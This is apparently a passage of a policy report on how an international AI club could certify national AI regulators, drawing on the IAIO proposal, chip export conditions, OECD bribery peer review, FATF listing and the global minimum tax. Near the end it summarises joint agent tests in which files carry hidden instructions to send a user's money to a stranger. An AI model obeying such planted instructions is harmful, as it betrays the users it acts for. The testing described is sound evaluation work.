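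Trager and colleagues acknowledged that governments would find the strong form harder to accept at first. If a few large markets left, the remaining members would have less to lose by leaving, and the arrangement might fall back to the basic form or collapse. But they noted that a similar requirement has worked in parts of shipping regulation. They also cited a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that treaties with a trade component had done much better.

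Even the strong form needs somebody willing to withdraw the certificate of a member that has the ban in law but ignores it. Governments may hesitate to do that when the member is a large market. The strong form also makes every ruling more consequential. When a refusal automatically triggers import bans in 12 countries, a government that dislikes the ban can no longer quietly decline to apply it, so its best chance of avoiding the ban is to influence the ruling.

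### Withholding chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a different penalty, borrowed from nuclear law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows exports of nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In Belfield's proposal, an International AI Agency would certify national regimes for frontier AI. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without a certified regime.

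Companies cannot usefully stockpile such chips because each new generation soon outclasses the last, so a threat to stop supply remains effective. A few firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical steps of production, and Belfield thought an agreement needed only a small group to participate actively. An import ban, by contrast, works only if large markets join.

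The two penalties would also hurt different countries. A closed market hurts countries that want to sell AI, while a chip ban hurts those that want to train or run large models at home, even if they export nothing. Belfield named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent the condition. Neither penalty would hurt a country that only buys finished AI services, and a chip ban would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. A club that wanted to influence the American regime would need to offer or withhold something else.

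Belfield conceded that the scheme would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into methods that use less computing. States without chips might also see it as an unfair hierarchy, as many see the nuclear treaty. China might regard it as hostile, but he replied that export controls already cut China off from advanced chips and that certification would at least offer a way to regain access. He also acknowledged that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if frontier AI stopped depending on ever more computing.

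Belfield said his proposed agency differs from the IAIO in degree. The IAIO would look at jurisdictions, while his agency would monitor companies and computing clusters and might one day inspect data centres. Direct inspection would give assessors better evidence about whether a regulator does its job. He was less clear about who would have the final say. The agency would certify regimes, but the participating states would reassess a country that returned to compliance.

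### When staff recommend and governments vote

Member governments will probably want to make the final decision on the staff's findings, because a ruling affects their economies. Trager and colleagues discussed weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus for the IAIO's governing body but did not settle how it should vote on a certificate, even though the voting rule can decide a case.

Suppose an outside country applies for approval from a club of 12 members. The secretariat's staff examine the country's regime and recommend approval. Seven governments agree. The other five do not dispute the safety findings but want to protect their own developers from competition.

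Under a simple majority, the seven votes in favor are enough to approve the country. A two-thirds rule requires eight, so approval fails by one vote. Under consensus, any one of the five objections would block approval. Under reverse consensus, the staff's recommendation to approve stands unless all 12 governments vote against it, so the country is approved. World Trade Organization members use reverse consensus to adopt dispute panel reports.

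Now suppose the staff recommend refusal because the country's regulator has never inspected a laboratory. The same seven governments want approval, perhaps because their banks and hospitals want the models, and the same five oppose it.

| Voting rule | Staff recommend approval | Staff recommend refusal | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Approved | Approved | Any seven governments |
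| Two-thirds | Refused, one vote short | Refused, one vote short | Any five governments that object |
| Consensus | Refused | Refused | Any one government that objects |
| Reverse consensus | Approved | Refused | The staff, unless all 12 governments oppose them |

Under every rule except reverse consensus, the staff's recommendation affects the result only if it changes somebody's vote. A simple majority accepts the regime even if the staff found it deficient, while a two-thirds rule or consensus rejects it even if they found it sound. Under the two-thirds rule, the country is one vote short, so a trade concession to a single government could decide whether its safety regime is accepted. If votes were weighted by economic size and the five objectors included the largest economies, they might win even under a simple majority.

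The default also matters when a certificate comes up for review. Under a two-thirds rule, five governments can expel a country with a sound regime if certificates lapse unless members renew them, or protect a country whose regime has collapsed if certificates continue until members vote to withdraw them. A member should not vote on its own case, because its vote alone could preserve a favourable recommendation under reverse consensus or block its expulsion under consensus.

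Reverse consensus leaves the governments almost no way to correct a bad assessment, since one supporter is enough to save it. A milder version would let the staff's recommendation stand unless eight of the 12 governments voted against it, so a large majority could overturn a mistake. In the example, both of the staff's recommendations would still stand, because only five governments oppose the approval and only seven oppose the refusal.

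Governments that vote against the staff should also have to publish reasons that address the evidence. The five objectors would no doubt describe their commercial worries as safety concerns, but everyone else could check those concerns against the staff's report. A ban that followed a favourable safety assessment and five commercial objections would also be difficult to defend under world trade rules. Trager and colleagues argued that trade restrictions on uncertified countries would be compatible with those rules, provided they were not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

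### Are permanent staff impartial?

Giving the staff so much power makes sense only if they are more impartial than the governments. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political economist Ranjit Lall challenged scholars who argued that international officials would escape control, using their independence to enlarge their budgets and influence or coming to treat rules as ends in themselves. An AI secretariat could plausibly come to treat rules this way, and would then reject a country with effective regulators because it had no AI-specific law.

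Lall, who later co-wrote the IAIO proposal, thought governments were the greater danger. Officials usually gain money and influence when their organisation does its job well. Governments create an organisation for a common purpose, but they have a reason to interfere when a later decision may hurt an ally or an industry at home. The five commercial objectors fit this description.

Lall measures independence by whether officials set the agenda and draft the budget, whether a single government can veto decisions, and whether governments supply all the money. He warns that founding rules cannot guarantee independence on any of these counts, because governments can get round the rules informally and no higher authority will stop them. He attributes independence in practice partly to outside partners who have reasons to defend the organisation, and partly to technical work that governments struggle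 to follow.

Lall (2023) extended the argument in *Making International Institutions Work* by comparing 54 institutions using performance ratings published by donor governments. The World Food Programme ranked 11th and the Food and Agriculture Organization 44th, although both are UN bodies in Rome that work on food security, have nearly universal membership and answer to similarly designed executive bodies. Formal design therefore seems a poor predictor of performance.

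These ratings are only indirect evidence about a judge of AI regimes. They measure, for example, whether an institution meets its goals, controls its costs and responds to the people it deals with. An institution could score well on all of these and still favour powerful countries. Many of the 54 institutions deliver food, vaccines or loans, and most of their members want that work to succeed. A comparability ruling is more likely to create a loser with a reason to interfere. The ratings also came from donors, who might not notice or mind if an institution was lenient towards them.

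The World Bank had the highest average rating of the 54 organizations in evaluations published up to the end of 2018. It produced *Doing Business*, an annual report that ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Governments cared about their rankings because investors read the report. The Bank suspended publication in 2020 after staff raised concerns about irregular data, and it later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

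The law firm WilmerHale reported in September 2021 that World Bank staff, under pressure from senior managers, had changed China's data in the 2018 edition of *Doing Business*. China ranked 85th in a draft and 78th in the published report. Chinese officials had complained about their country's ranking, and the Bank wanted China's support for a capital increase it was negotiating. The Bank's own review had already found irregularities in the 2020 edition's data on Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan had been ranked six places too low. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive and by 2021 ran the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rejected the findings about her own role, and the IMF's board kept her in post after reviewing the matter. The Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it released WilmerHale's report.

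The affair fits Lall's view that powerful members are the main threat, since the managers cared about China because of its weight in the Bank. But the pressure came through the Bank's own management, and no government had to vote. Reverse consensus would make this kind of pressure more attractive, because a country that cannot win over the members would focus on the people who write the recommendation. The affair also qualifies Lall's point about technical work, because the complexity that keeps governments out can also hide what managers do. Outsiders cannot easily notice a few altered answers in a very large data set.

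Some fairly simple precautions would help. The assessors could lodge their findings with an outside auditor before any manager saw them, and sign and explain every later change. The official who raises money from members should have no authority over the assessors. Trager and colleagues suggested that the governing body might elect the IAIO's staff for limited terms, with quotas to give every region a share. Quotas would bring in people who know different legal systems, but an assessor seeking re-election would need votes from governments she might have to judge. A single long term, with no re-election, would remove the incentive to please them.

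### Hiring experts and keeping secrets

A secretariat can reduce duplicated work. If 20 governments each assessed the other 19, they would need 380 assessments, but with a shared staff they would need only 20. The staff would also see many regimes, so they could recognise an excuse they had already heard from another regulator.

A secretariat would find it hard to recruit experienced AI researchers, because a frontier developer can offer them several times an international official's pay, often with shares. Certifying countries would require fewer of them than testing every model. Much of the work suits lawyers and former inspectors from aviation, medicines or finance, whom a secretariat can more easily afford. The secretariat would still need some staff who could tell a good model test from a bad one. It could borrow them from national regulators or developers, but they might remain loyal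 to an employer they expected to return to.

Even excellent staff need access to evidence, and governments may fear that international assessors would leak their companies' technology. The fear has some basis. Trager and colleagues noted that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. They mainly proposed to prevent this by keeping the IAIO's staff out of the leading laboratories. National regulators would inspect the companies and the IAIO would assess the regulators, so algorithms and training methods would stay with authorities that the developer's own government controls.

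The staff who write the standards might still need some secret knowledge. The paper draws on how the IAEA handles intelligence from member states. The agency has staff sign non-disclosure agreements, limits who can see the material and punishes breaches. A state can also brief the director general and a few colleagues in private. A government could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, though other members might then be harder to persuade. Some standards need no secret knowledge. For example, an evaluator can check whether a model gives instructions for terrorism without knowing how the developer trained it.

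Trager and colleagues did not claim this would solve the problem. In their example, a discovery makes training ten times more efficient, so developers could build a dangerous model while staying below the club's computing threshold. But the government that knew about the discovery would hesitate to share it with an organisation that included its rivals.

Keeping the staff out of laboratories also weakens their evidence. The assessed government would supply most of the record, as foreign governments did for the American fisheries findings, and it could conceal its regulator's failures along with its companies' secrets. Tests of released models would supply only some of the missing evidence. Scholefield and colleagues reported that the UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A club could ask for more evidence without entering a laboratory. Its staff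 might choose inspection files at random, read them on the regulator's premises with the technical details blacked out, and interview the inspectors who wrote them.

### Seats and money

Most countries have no frontier developer, but their citizens are exposed to frontier models. Trager and colleagues wanted these countries on the IAIO's board, alongside frontier states, technical experts and civil society. They also saw a case for giving the most advanced states extra influence, because those states might otherwise not join. The IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten members that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology, so the holders can change as other countries catch up.

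In a club of 12 with only two frontier states, equal votes would let the other ten outvote the governments that hold most of the evidence. Weighting votes heavily towards those two would give the ten little reason to accept the results. To address both problems, the frontier states and the other ten could each have a veto over the test applied to every country, but not over a ruling on a named country. Outside countries would still have no vote, though the secretariat could let them respond to a draft report. The institution that the Call for Control suggests would give more countries a voice but would probably take much longer to set up.

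Funders can gain power over a secretariat even when votes are carefully distributed. In remarks that the University of Oxford published for the launch of his book, Lall warned against letting powerful members capture institutions for narrow foreign policy ends. His work suggests finding income that governments do not control. That is sensible for most organisations, but the obvious private donors to an AI secretariat are AI developers, whose market access would depend on its rulings. Companies already have a part in designing these institutions. The IAIO proposal has 12 authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, although the report includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their employers' views.

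Fixed dues from members, agreed several years ahead, would be safer than company money, and a cap on each member's share would help too. If a secretariat costs $60 million a year and one government pays 40%, that government can threaten to withhold $24 million, which could force the secretariat to dismiss two in five of its staff. With a cap of 15%, the government could withhold only $9 million, which a reserve fund could cover for a year or two. The other 11 members would have to contribute another $15 million, or about $1.4 million each.

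## How does peer review on the OECD model reach a verdict, and how far can it be trusted?

Peer review needs a smaller central budget than a secretariat that does everything itself, because governments lend their own officials as assessors and pay for their travel. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery is the most useful example for an AI club, because it judges how well governments police companies whose misconduct mostly hurts people abroad. Its more than 40 member countries have joined a 1997 convention that requires them to punish companies for bribing foreign officials. Exporters may lose some contracts if their government enforces the convention and win some if it doesn't.

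### From questionnaire to published report

The group's current round of reviews follows a guide from the OECD (2023). The assessed state first answers a standard questionnaire and extra questions about its own record. Two member countries act as lead examiners and each supplies two experts, at least one of whom should be a law enforcement official who has worked on corruption. If possible, one examining country has a legal system like the assessed state's, and one took part in the previous review.

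The experts and a few OECD staff then visit for two to four days. They question prosecutors, judges, members of parliament, companies and campaign groups, and compare the answers. The government must make available any official the team asks to see, though it may withhold information that its own laws protect. Its officials may sit in on the team's meetings with outsiders as long as they don't intervene, so a campaigner may have to criticise prosecutors in front of other government officials.

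Real cases matter most in these conversations. If a newspaper has reported that a company bribed a foreign minister, the examiners can ask who investigated, how long it took and why nobody was charged. The convention forbids prosecutors to consider who the suspect is or how a case might affect relations with another state. Examiners need names and details to check whether prosecutors follow this rule, but they leave confidential ones out of the report.

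The OECD's staff write a preliminary report that includes the examiners' views, and the examiners decide what to change. The assessed state comments on the draft, and the whole group receives it at least three weeks before meeting. If the examiners disagree with one another or with the staff about a recommendation, they must record the disagreement in the draft so that the group can settle it.

The group reads the draft three times. At the first reading, members debate the substance. At the second, they discuss the recommendations and the press release, and decide whether the country needs closer follow-up. At the third, they adopt the report. Between readings, the examiners and the assessed country meet privately to revise the text. The OECD publishes the report, and within two years the country must report what it has done about each recommendation. The group then marks each recommendation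 as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented.

### No veto for the assessed state

The group works by "consensus minus one", so every member except the country under review must accept a report. That country can have its objections printed in full but can't block adoption.

Britain's experience shows why it matters that a reviewed government cannot veto the report. In December 2006 its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, after ministers argued that the case endangered national security. The Working Group sent examiners back for an additional review. In October 2008 it published a report that criticised Britain's outdated bribery law and suggested that British companies might need extra scrutiny from their business partners. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. The review was not the only cause, since British law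 reformers had wanted a new law for years, but a government with a veto could have stopped the criticism from being published.

The rule stops the assessed state from blocking an adverse report, but it doesn't stop the state's allies. In a club of 12, the other 11 members must all agree, so a single loyal ally can block the report. More often, the others probably soften a few sentences to win the ally's agreement. Outsiders can't tell what changed, because the group debates in private and publishes only the final text. An AI club could reduce this problem by letting two-thirds of the other members adopt a report, and by publishing the examiners' draft beside the final version.

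The OECD at least keeps its judgement of a country's laws separate from the country's political standing. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, it suspended Russia from the working group in April 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine but made an exception for monitoring under the Anti-Bribery Convention.

### What happens after a bad report

The Working Group can demand extra reports, write to ministers, send a high-level mission or issue a public statement, but it can't fine a country or close a market to it. The nearest it comes to a commercial penalty is announcing, after a confidential warning, that the country's companies may deserve closer checks by those who deal with them.

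These tools have had limited success. The OECD quotes the campaign group Transparency International as calling OECD reviews the "gold standard" of monitoring. But in 2022 Transparency International found active enforcement against foreign bribery in only two of 47 leading exporting countries. Governments had been monitored well for more than twenty years without prosecuting many companies.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, uses a similar method with more serious consequences. It is based at the OECD in Paris but is a separate body. Its assessors first grade a country's technical compliance with 40 recommendations. They then grade its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether banks report suspicious payments and whether courts convict launderers.

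In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, six low grades out of 11 were enough to start a listing procedure. A country that then fails to fix its main problems in time goes on a public "grey list" of states under increased monitoring. The FATF also keeps a separate black list of a few countries, and it asks governments to apply stricter checks to them and, in the worst cases, countermeasures.

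Banks and investors do much of the enforcing. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) and earlier work, the political scientist Julia Morse argued that they treat a listed country as riskier, which gives its government a reason to change the law. She found that listed countries were quicker to adopt the required laws against terrorist financing. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors.

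An AI club would write its consequences into law, as the IAIO proposal does, and would depend less on the market's reaction. But Morse's work suggests that insurers and large customers in countries outside the club might also avoid developers from a state with a published bad grade, if they trusted whoever gave it.

### Are the grades inflated?

A third body, the OECD-hosted Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, checks whether countries give one another tax information on request. It combines its grades on separate points into one overall rating, from compliant to non-compliant, and the EU uses that rating when it draws up its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions.

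The Global Forum published its first overall ratings in November 2013, and the FATF reviewed its own results in 2022. The share of good grades depended heavily on what the assessors examined.

| Body | What it graded | Share with good grades |
|---|---|---|
| FATF, 2022 | Laws and regulations on paper | 76% of countries |
| FATF, 2022 | Whether company owners can be identified in practice | About 10% |
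| FATF, 2022 | Whether banks and other firms prevent laundering in practice | 3% |
| Global Forum, 2013 | Overall exchange of tax information | 88% (44 of 50) |

The FATF's effectiveness grades don't look inflated, since its assessors have marked down powerful members too. In 2016 they gave the United States the lowest grade for making company ownership transparent. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The United States was never close to being put on the grey list, because its other grades were good.

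The grades for written law deserve more suspicion. A country that passes a statute between evaluations can ask the FATF to raise its grade for written law, while its effectiveness grades normally stay the same until the next full evaluation. Grades for written law therefore tend to rise over time even if enforcement doesn't change.

The Global Forum's 88% pass rate also overstates how well jurisdictions did, because it leaves out 14, including Switzerland and Panama, whose laws were so poor that the Global Forum had not yet let them into the second phase, where it awarded overall ratings. If they had counted as failures, the pass rate would have been 69% (44 of 64). Luxembourg was one of four jurisdictions rated non-compliant in 2013, and two years later it was rated largely compliant. It had changed its laws in the meantime, so the upgrade may show that public grades prompt reform, but it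 may also show that the Global Forum readily forgave a European financial centre. An outsider can't tell which from the grades alone, and would need to know whether foreign tax inspectors got the information they asked for.

An AI club should therefore grade a country's law and its enforcement separately, and grant market access based only on the enforcement grade. A country that has passed a good AI statute but never used it could get a deadline to start enforcing it instead of a certificate.

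### Do allies go easy on each other?

The best numbers on favouritism come from the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records and the state under review announces which recommendations it accepts. In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) studied 41,066 of these recommendations and placed each on a three-point scale, with praise and minor requests at the bottom and demands for a specific change at the top.

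The analysis first covered 58,224 pairings of a potential reviewer with a state under review. Reviewers made recommendations in about a quarter of them. It controlled for region, for differences in how well the two countries protected people from abuses such as torture, and for fixed traits of each country. Reviewers were more lenient toward governments that voted like them at the UN. An increase of one standard deviation in voting similarity lowered average severity by 0.13 points. Military allies were more lenient by about 0.05 points, and donors were also more lenient toward countries that received a large share of their aid.

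These effects are modest on a scale from one to three. But friendly states were also more likely to speak at all, and speaking time is short. At Tunisia's 2008 review, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate the country, less than three years before a popular uprising overthrew its government.

Terman and Voeten then examined how states responded. Governments accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations and 56% of the most demanding ones. Among demanding recommendations on similar subjects, acceptance was eight percentage points higher when the reviewer's UN voting was one standard deviation closer to the government's own. Governments also accepted recommendations from their arms suppliers more often. Allies criticised less, but governments took their criticism more seriously, perhaps because they could not dismiss it as hostility.

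For a comparability ruling, close allies' leniency matters more than their added influence on the assessed state, because a refusal takes effect whether or not that state accepts it. A club might therefore keep close allies off the examining team but ask one to deliver the list of fixes.

States seem to trade lenient reviews less than one might expect. Those that faced their own UN review in the same year were no gentler with others. However, Terman and Voeten did not test whether a state is gentler with the particular country that will soon review it, which would be the greater danger in a club of 12.

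OECD reviews are probably less biased than UN ones because the Working Group's experts and staff produce a single report and have to defend it to everyone, whereas at the UN each government speaks through its diplomats. Political ties could still affect the plenary debates, but these are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat Terman and Voeten's test on them.

*Fears of Peers?* (2019), by Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen, draws on surveys and interviews with people involved in five peer reviews. The reviews put different amounts of pressure on states. The design of the review and whether participants accepted pressure as a proper part of it explained these differences better than the policy area, the host organisation or the expertise of those involved, none of which accounted for them. Officials may overrate a process that takes up their time, so their perceptions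 are weak evidence of influence. Still, an AI club would have to copy the OECD's rules and recruit governments willing to be criticised, because it could not expect the OECD's name to make its reviews effective.

### Qualified laws under the global minimum tax

The reviews described so far exist mainly to make countries improve. The global minimum tax raises a problem closer to an AI club's, because governments need a yes-or-no verdict on one another's laws before they can apply their own.

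The tax is meant to make large multinationals pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. More than 140 countries negotiate its rules through the Inclusive Framework, which OECD staff support. Suppose a French company earns profits in a country that taxes them at 5%. That country has the first right to collect the missing 10%, known as the top-up. If it doesn't, France can collect it as the home of the parent company. If the parent's country has no law for collecting the top-up, other countries where the company operates can collect it under a backstop rule. A government must not collect the top-up when another with a better claim has a "qualified" law, so all governments need the same list of qualified laws.

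Members chose a common peer review to produce that list. According to the OECD's *Qualified Status under the Global Minimum Tax* (2025), this takes less work than having every country review every other, treats all countries equally and lets companies know each country's status. To qualify, a country's law must produce outcomes consistent with the model rules. A full review will examine the legislation in detail, and continuing monitoring will cover how officials apply it.

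Because full reviews would take too long, the members began with a simpler procedure:

1. A government certifies that its own law passes, and sends the OECD's staff a summary of the law's main features.
2. The staff share the summary with all members, any of which may ask questions.
3. If nobody asks, or the government answers to everyone's satisfaction, the law gains qualified status for a transitional period.
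4. If doubts remain, the members can refuse that status by consensus minus one.
5. If they can't agree, the government's own certificate stands, though the full review may come sooner.

The last step lets a single ally secure a favourable result, at least for a while. If 139 governments thought a law deficient and one disagreed, the law would still count as qualified until the full review. An ally's veto more usually holds up an adverse report, as it can in the Working Group on Bribery.

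Approving a law before its full review is reasonable for tax. A mistaken approval may cost some governments revenue, but companies can rely on the list in the meantime because a law that later fails the review does not lose its status retrospectively. The same approach would be reckless for frontier AI, where a model admitted by mistake could cause harm before the full review began.

The published list also shows little about refusals. The OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status* explains that a law's absence from the list means only that nobody has started or completed the procedure. A club's public record should show applications, approvals and refusals, with reasons.

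### The American exception

The United States had its own minimum taxes and did not adopt the common rules. President Trump withdrew the country from the project on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration objected most to the backstop, which could let other countries tax profits that American companies earned at home. In May, Congress proposed an extra tax on people and companies connected with countries that had such rules. The G7 agreed in principle in June to exempt American-owned multinationals, and Congress then dropped the proposal, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*.

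The rest of the Inclusive Framework still had to agree. Many members worried that the exemption would put their own companies at a disadvantage. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* recounts that some EU states were among those still objecting in December. The members missed their year-end deadline and approved the package on 5 January 2026.

Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), a country's multinationals can escape both the parent-country tax and the backstop if its tax system meets several conditions. At home, the country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a minimum tax of at least 15%. It must also tax its companies' foreign profits broadly, including profits kept abroad, prevent certain ways of shifting profits, and give companies credit for minimum taxes they pay to other countries. There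 must be no material risk that its multinationals pay less than 15% overall, either at home or on their combined foreign operations.

The United States was the only country on the list as of 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*. Other members could ask the Inclusive Framework to assess their existing systems by mid-2026, or apply in 2027 or 2028.

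Critics attributed the outcome to American power. Alex Cobham of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, called the package a "bending of the knee to Trump" in Common Dreams' *Victory for Corporate Tax Dodgers as OECD Approves Watered-Down Global Minimum Tax*. Zorka Milin of the FACT Coalition, another campaign group, said it would let the largest American companies keep parking profits in tax havens. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the deal a historic victory for American sovereignty.

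Defenders answer that the idea was not new. Grant Thornton's *OECD side-by-side Pillar 2* points out that members had discussed how the American system might coexist with theirs since the early plans for the tax, including in a July 2021 statement. Defenders can also point to a substantive stated reason, that American law already taxes companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

They can also point out that much of the system survived. Any country may still collect its own minimum tax from American companies on profits they earn there, so a tax haven that adopts one gets the money instead of losing it to the exemption. Sarson (2026), in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, argued that the project could have collapsed if its main backers had left or if other large economies had demanded exemptions too, but neither had happened. He thought the conditions for an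 exemption left little room for countries without an American-style minimum tax to bargain for one.

The package also constrains the United States somewhat. A listed country must report any material change to its tax system within three months, and the members will then consider what to do. The members have also promised to study the package's effects by 2029 and act on any substantial risks they find.

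These answers show that the exemption had limits and reasons, but they don't refute the charge. The G7 promised the exemption in June 2025, six months before the conditions came. The conditions also differ from the original test in a way that suits the United States. Suppose an American company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5% and the same amount in one that taxes it at 25%. It pays $30 million in all, an average of 15%, so it appears to meet the minimum when its foreign operations are combined. The original rules work country by country, so they would have required roughly another $10 million on the profits taxed at 5%, before allowances for staff and equipment. With the exemption, only the low-tax country can collect that money.

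The members had reasons to accept this, since a retaliatory American tax might have cost them more than their own tax would have raised. But they made a political choice and recorded it as the result of an assessment. An AI club might face the same pressure to accept the American regime, through the threat of tariffs or lost access to American models. If it gave way, it would do better to call the decision an exemption, give it an expiry date and leave its safety test unchanged. Other countries could then still trust the club's other rulings, and its members would not have told their citizens that a regime was safe when they had accepted it only to avoid retaliation.

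### What an AI club could borrow

Most of the Working Group's procedure would suit frontier AI. Examiners could ask a regulator what it did about each serious incident at a developer it supervises, as they ask prosecutors about each bribery allegation. They could question whistleblowers and independent testers without officials in the room, which would improve on the OECD's practice. The ban on a veto and the two-year follow-up would need little change, but a round meant to take five to seven years would be far too slow.

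Examiners would be much harder to find. Every country in the Working Group has prosecutors, so each can send someone who has done the work under review. Few states have a frontier developer, and fewer still have officials who have inspected one. If a club of 12 had two frontier states, and each review needed at least one examining country with such experience, those two would have to do six reviews each. The Working Group asks its members for two per round. If the club also judged 20 outside countries, each frontier state would have 16 reviews. The two would also be the only experienced examiners of each other, and might agree to give each other favourable reviews.

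Former inspectors from other industries could do much of the work, as they could in a secretariat. Countries without AI developers have such people, and have no companies competing with those under review. Several review teams could share the scarce specialists in model testing.

Secrecy would also limit the visits, since a government's right to withhold protected information might cover most of what examiners need. Another reason to use examiners from countries without AI developers is that a state might accept them more readily than officials from a rival AI power.

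Peer review also gains much of its legitimacy from reciprocity. A member of the Working Group accepts criticism partly because its critics will be reviewed too. An outside country that applied to an AI club would not get to review the members, so the process would look to it much like an inspection by a foreign government. The club could invite outside countries to supply experts for reviews of members, and publish the members' grades before it refused any applicant.

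The OECD already collects AI safety information, but about companies rather than states. Under the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023, developers voluntarily answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and since 2025 the OECD has published their answers. No examiner visits the companies to check these answers, and no regulator is held accountable for them. Future examiners could still use the answers by picking a safeguard that a developer claims to apply and asking the developer's home regulator when it last checked that safeguard.

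## Could the network of AI safety institutes act as judge?

Peer reviewers and secretariat staff would both need help from people who can test a frontier model. Governments already employ some of these people in their AI safety institutes. The institute network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part through the European Commission's AI Office.

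The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul that May, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would fill the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the words "safety institutes" from the network's name. The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities, the pace of AI development and a stronger focus on the science of measurement in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, as Hersey and Yoo (2025) noted in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. The UK became the network's coordinator at the same meeting. Its main task for 2026 was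 to turn what members had learned into detailed guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. No government has announced that the coordinator may direct other members.

### A forum with no mandate to judge states

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the network as a forum and lists four kinds of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and help for countries with less expertise. It gives the network no authority to assess a country's laws or regulators and no procedure for settling a disputed finding. Members promise to share test results "as appropriate", which lets each government withhold its own.

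The network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises independent evaluators on tests that software can mark, which is also far from judging states. Evaluators should decide in advance what to measure, refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, and check a sample of the automated marks against human ones. The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks), studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous work, or how to interpret results. A club would need most of what the guide omits to decide whether a regime lets dangerous models through. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

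### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint tests, which are the best available evidence of how they might work together on a ruling.

| Date | What the institutes tested | Leaders | Who ran models, where documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages | United States, UK, Singapore | The three leaders |
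| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore for all ten languages; Australia also ran its own tests |
| July 2025 | Agents, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity | Singapore for fraud and leaks, UK for cybersecurity | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU AI Office, France, South Korea |

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) names Japan among the leaders of the second exercise. The United States did not take part in the third.

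*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leakage tests. The institutes gave two AI agents 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leakage, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a batch of tweets to post, one of which included a password.

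An agent passed if it refused the harmful task, ignored the hidden instruction or left out the password. It failed if it refused harmless tasks, so an agent could not pass by refusing everything. Two other AI models marked the results, and human annotators then gave their own verdicts.

Singapore ran these tests with its own software, while France and South Korea tried variations. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them.

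*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines every member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The researchers found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, though they could not tell whether this was by choice. If a ruling depended on similar tests, a few institutes would produce most of the evidence, and the others would mostly translate, annotate and comment.

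### When testers disagree

The joint tests reveal little about how much two institutes' results would differ on the same model, because Singapore did most of the language testing for everyone. The Commission recognised in its account of the third exercise that small changes in test design can significantly change the results. Testers have to choose how to word a task, how many attempts to allow, how much computing power the model may use to reason, and whether to leave its safeguards on. Even with identical choices, a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

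Marking adds more variation. Adan and colleagues reported that automated marking in the agent tests was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute could check the Kiswahili answers, but no Indian institute took part, although the tests covered two Indian languages.

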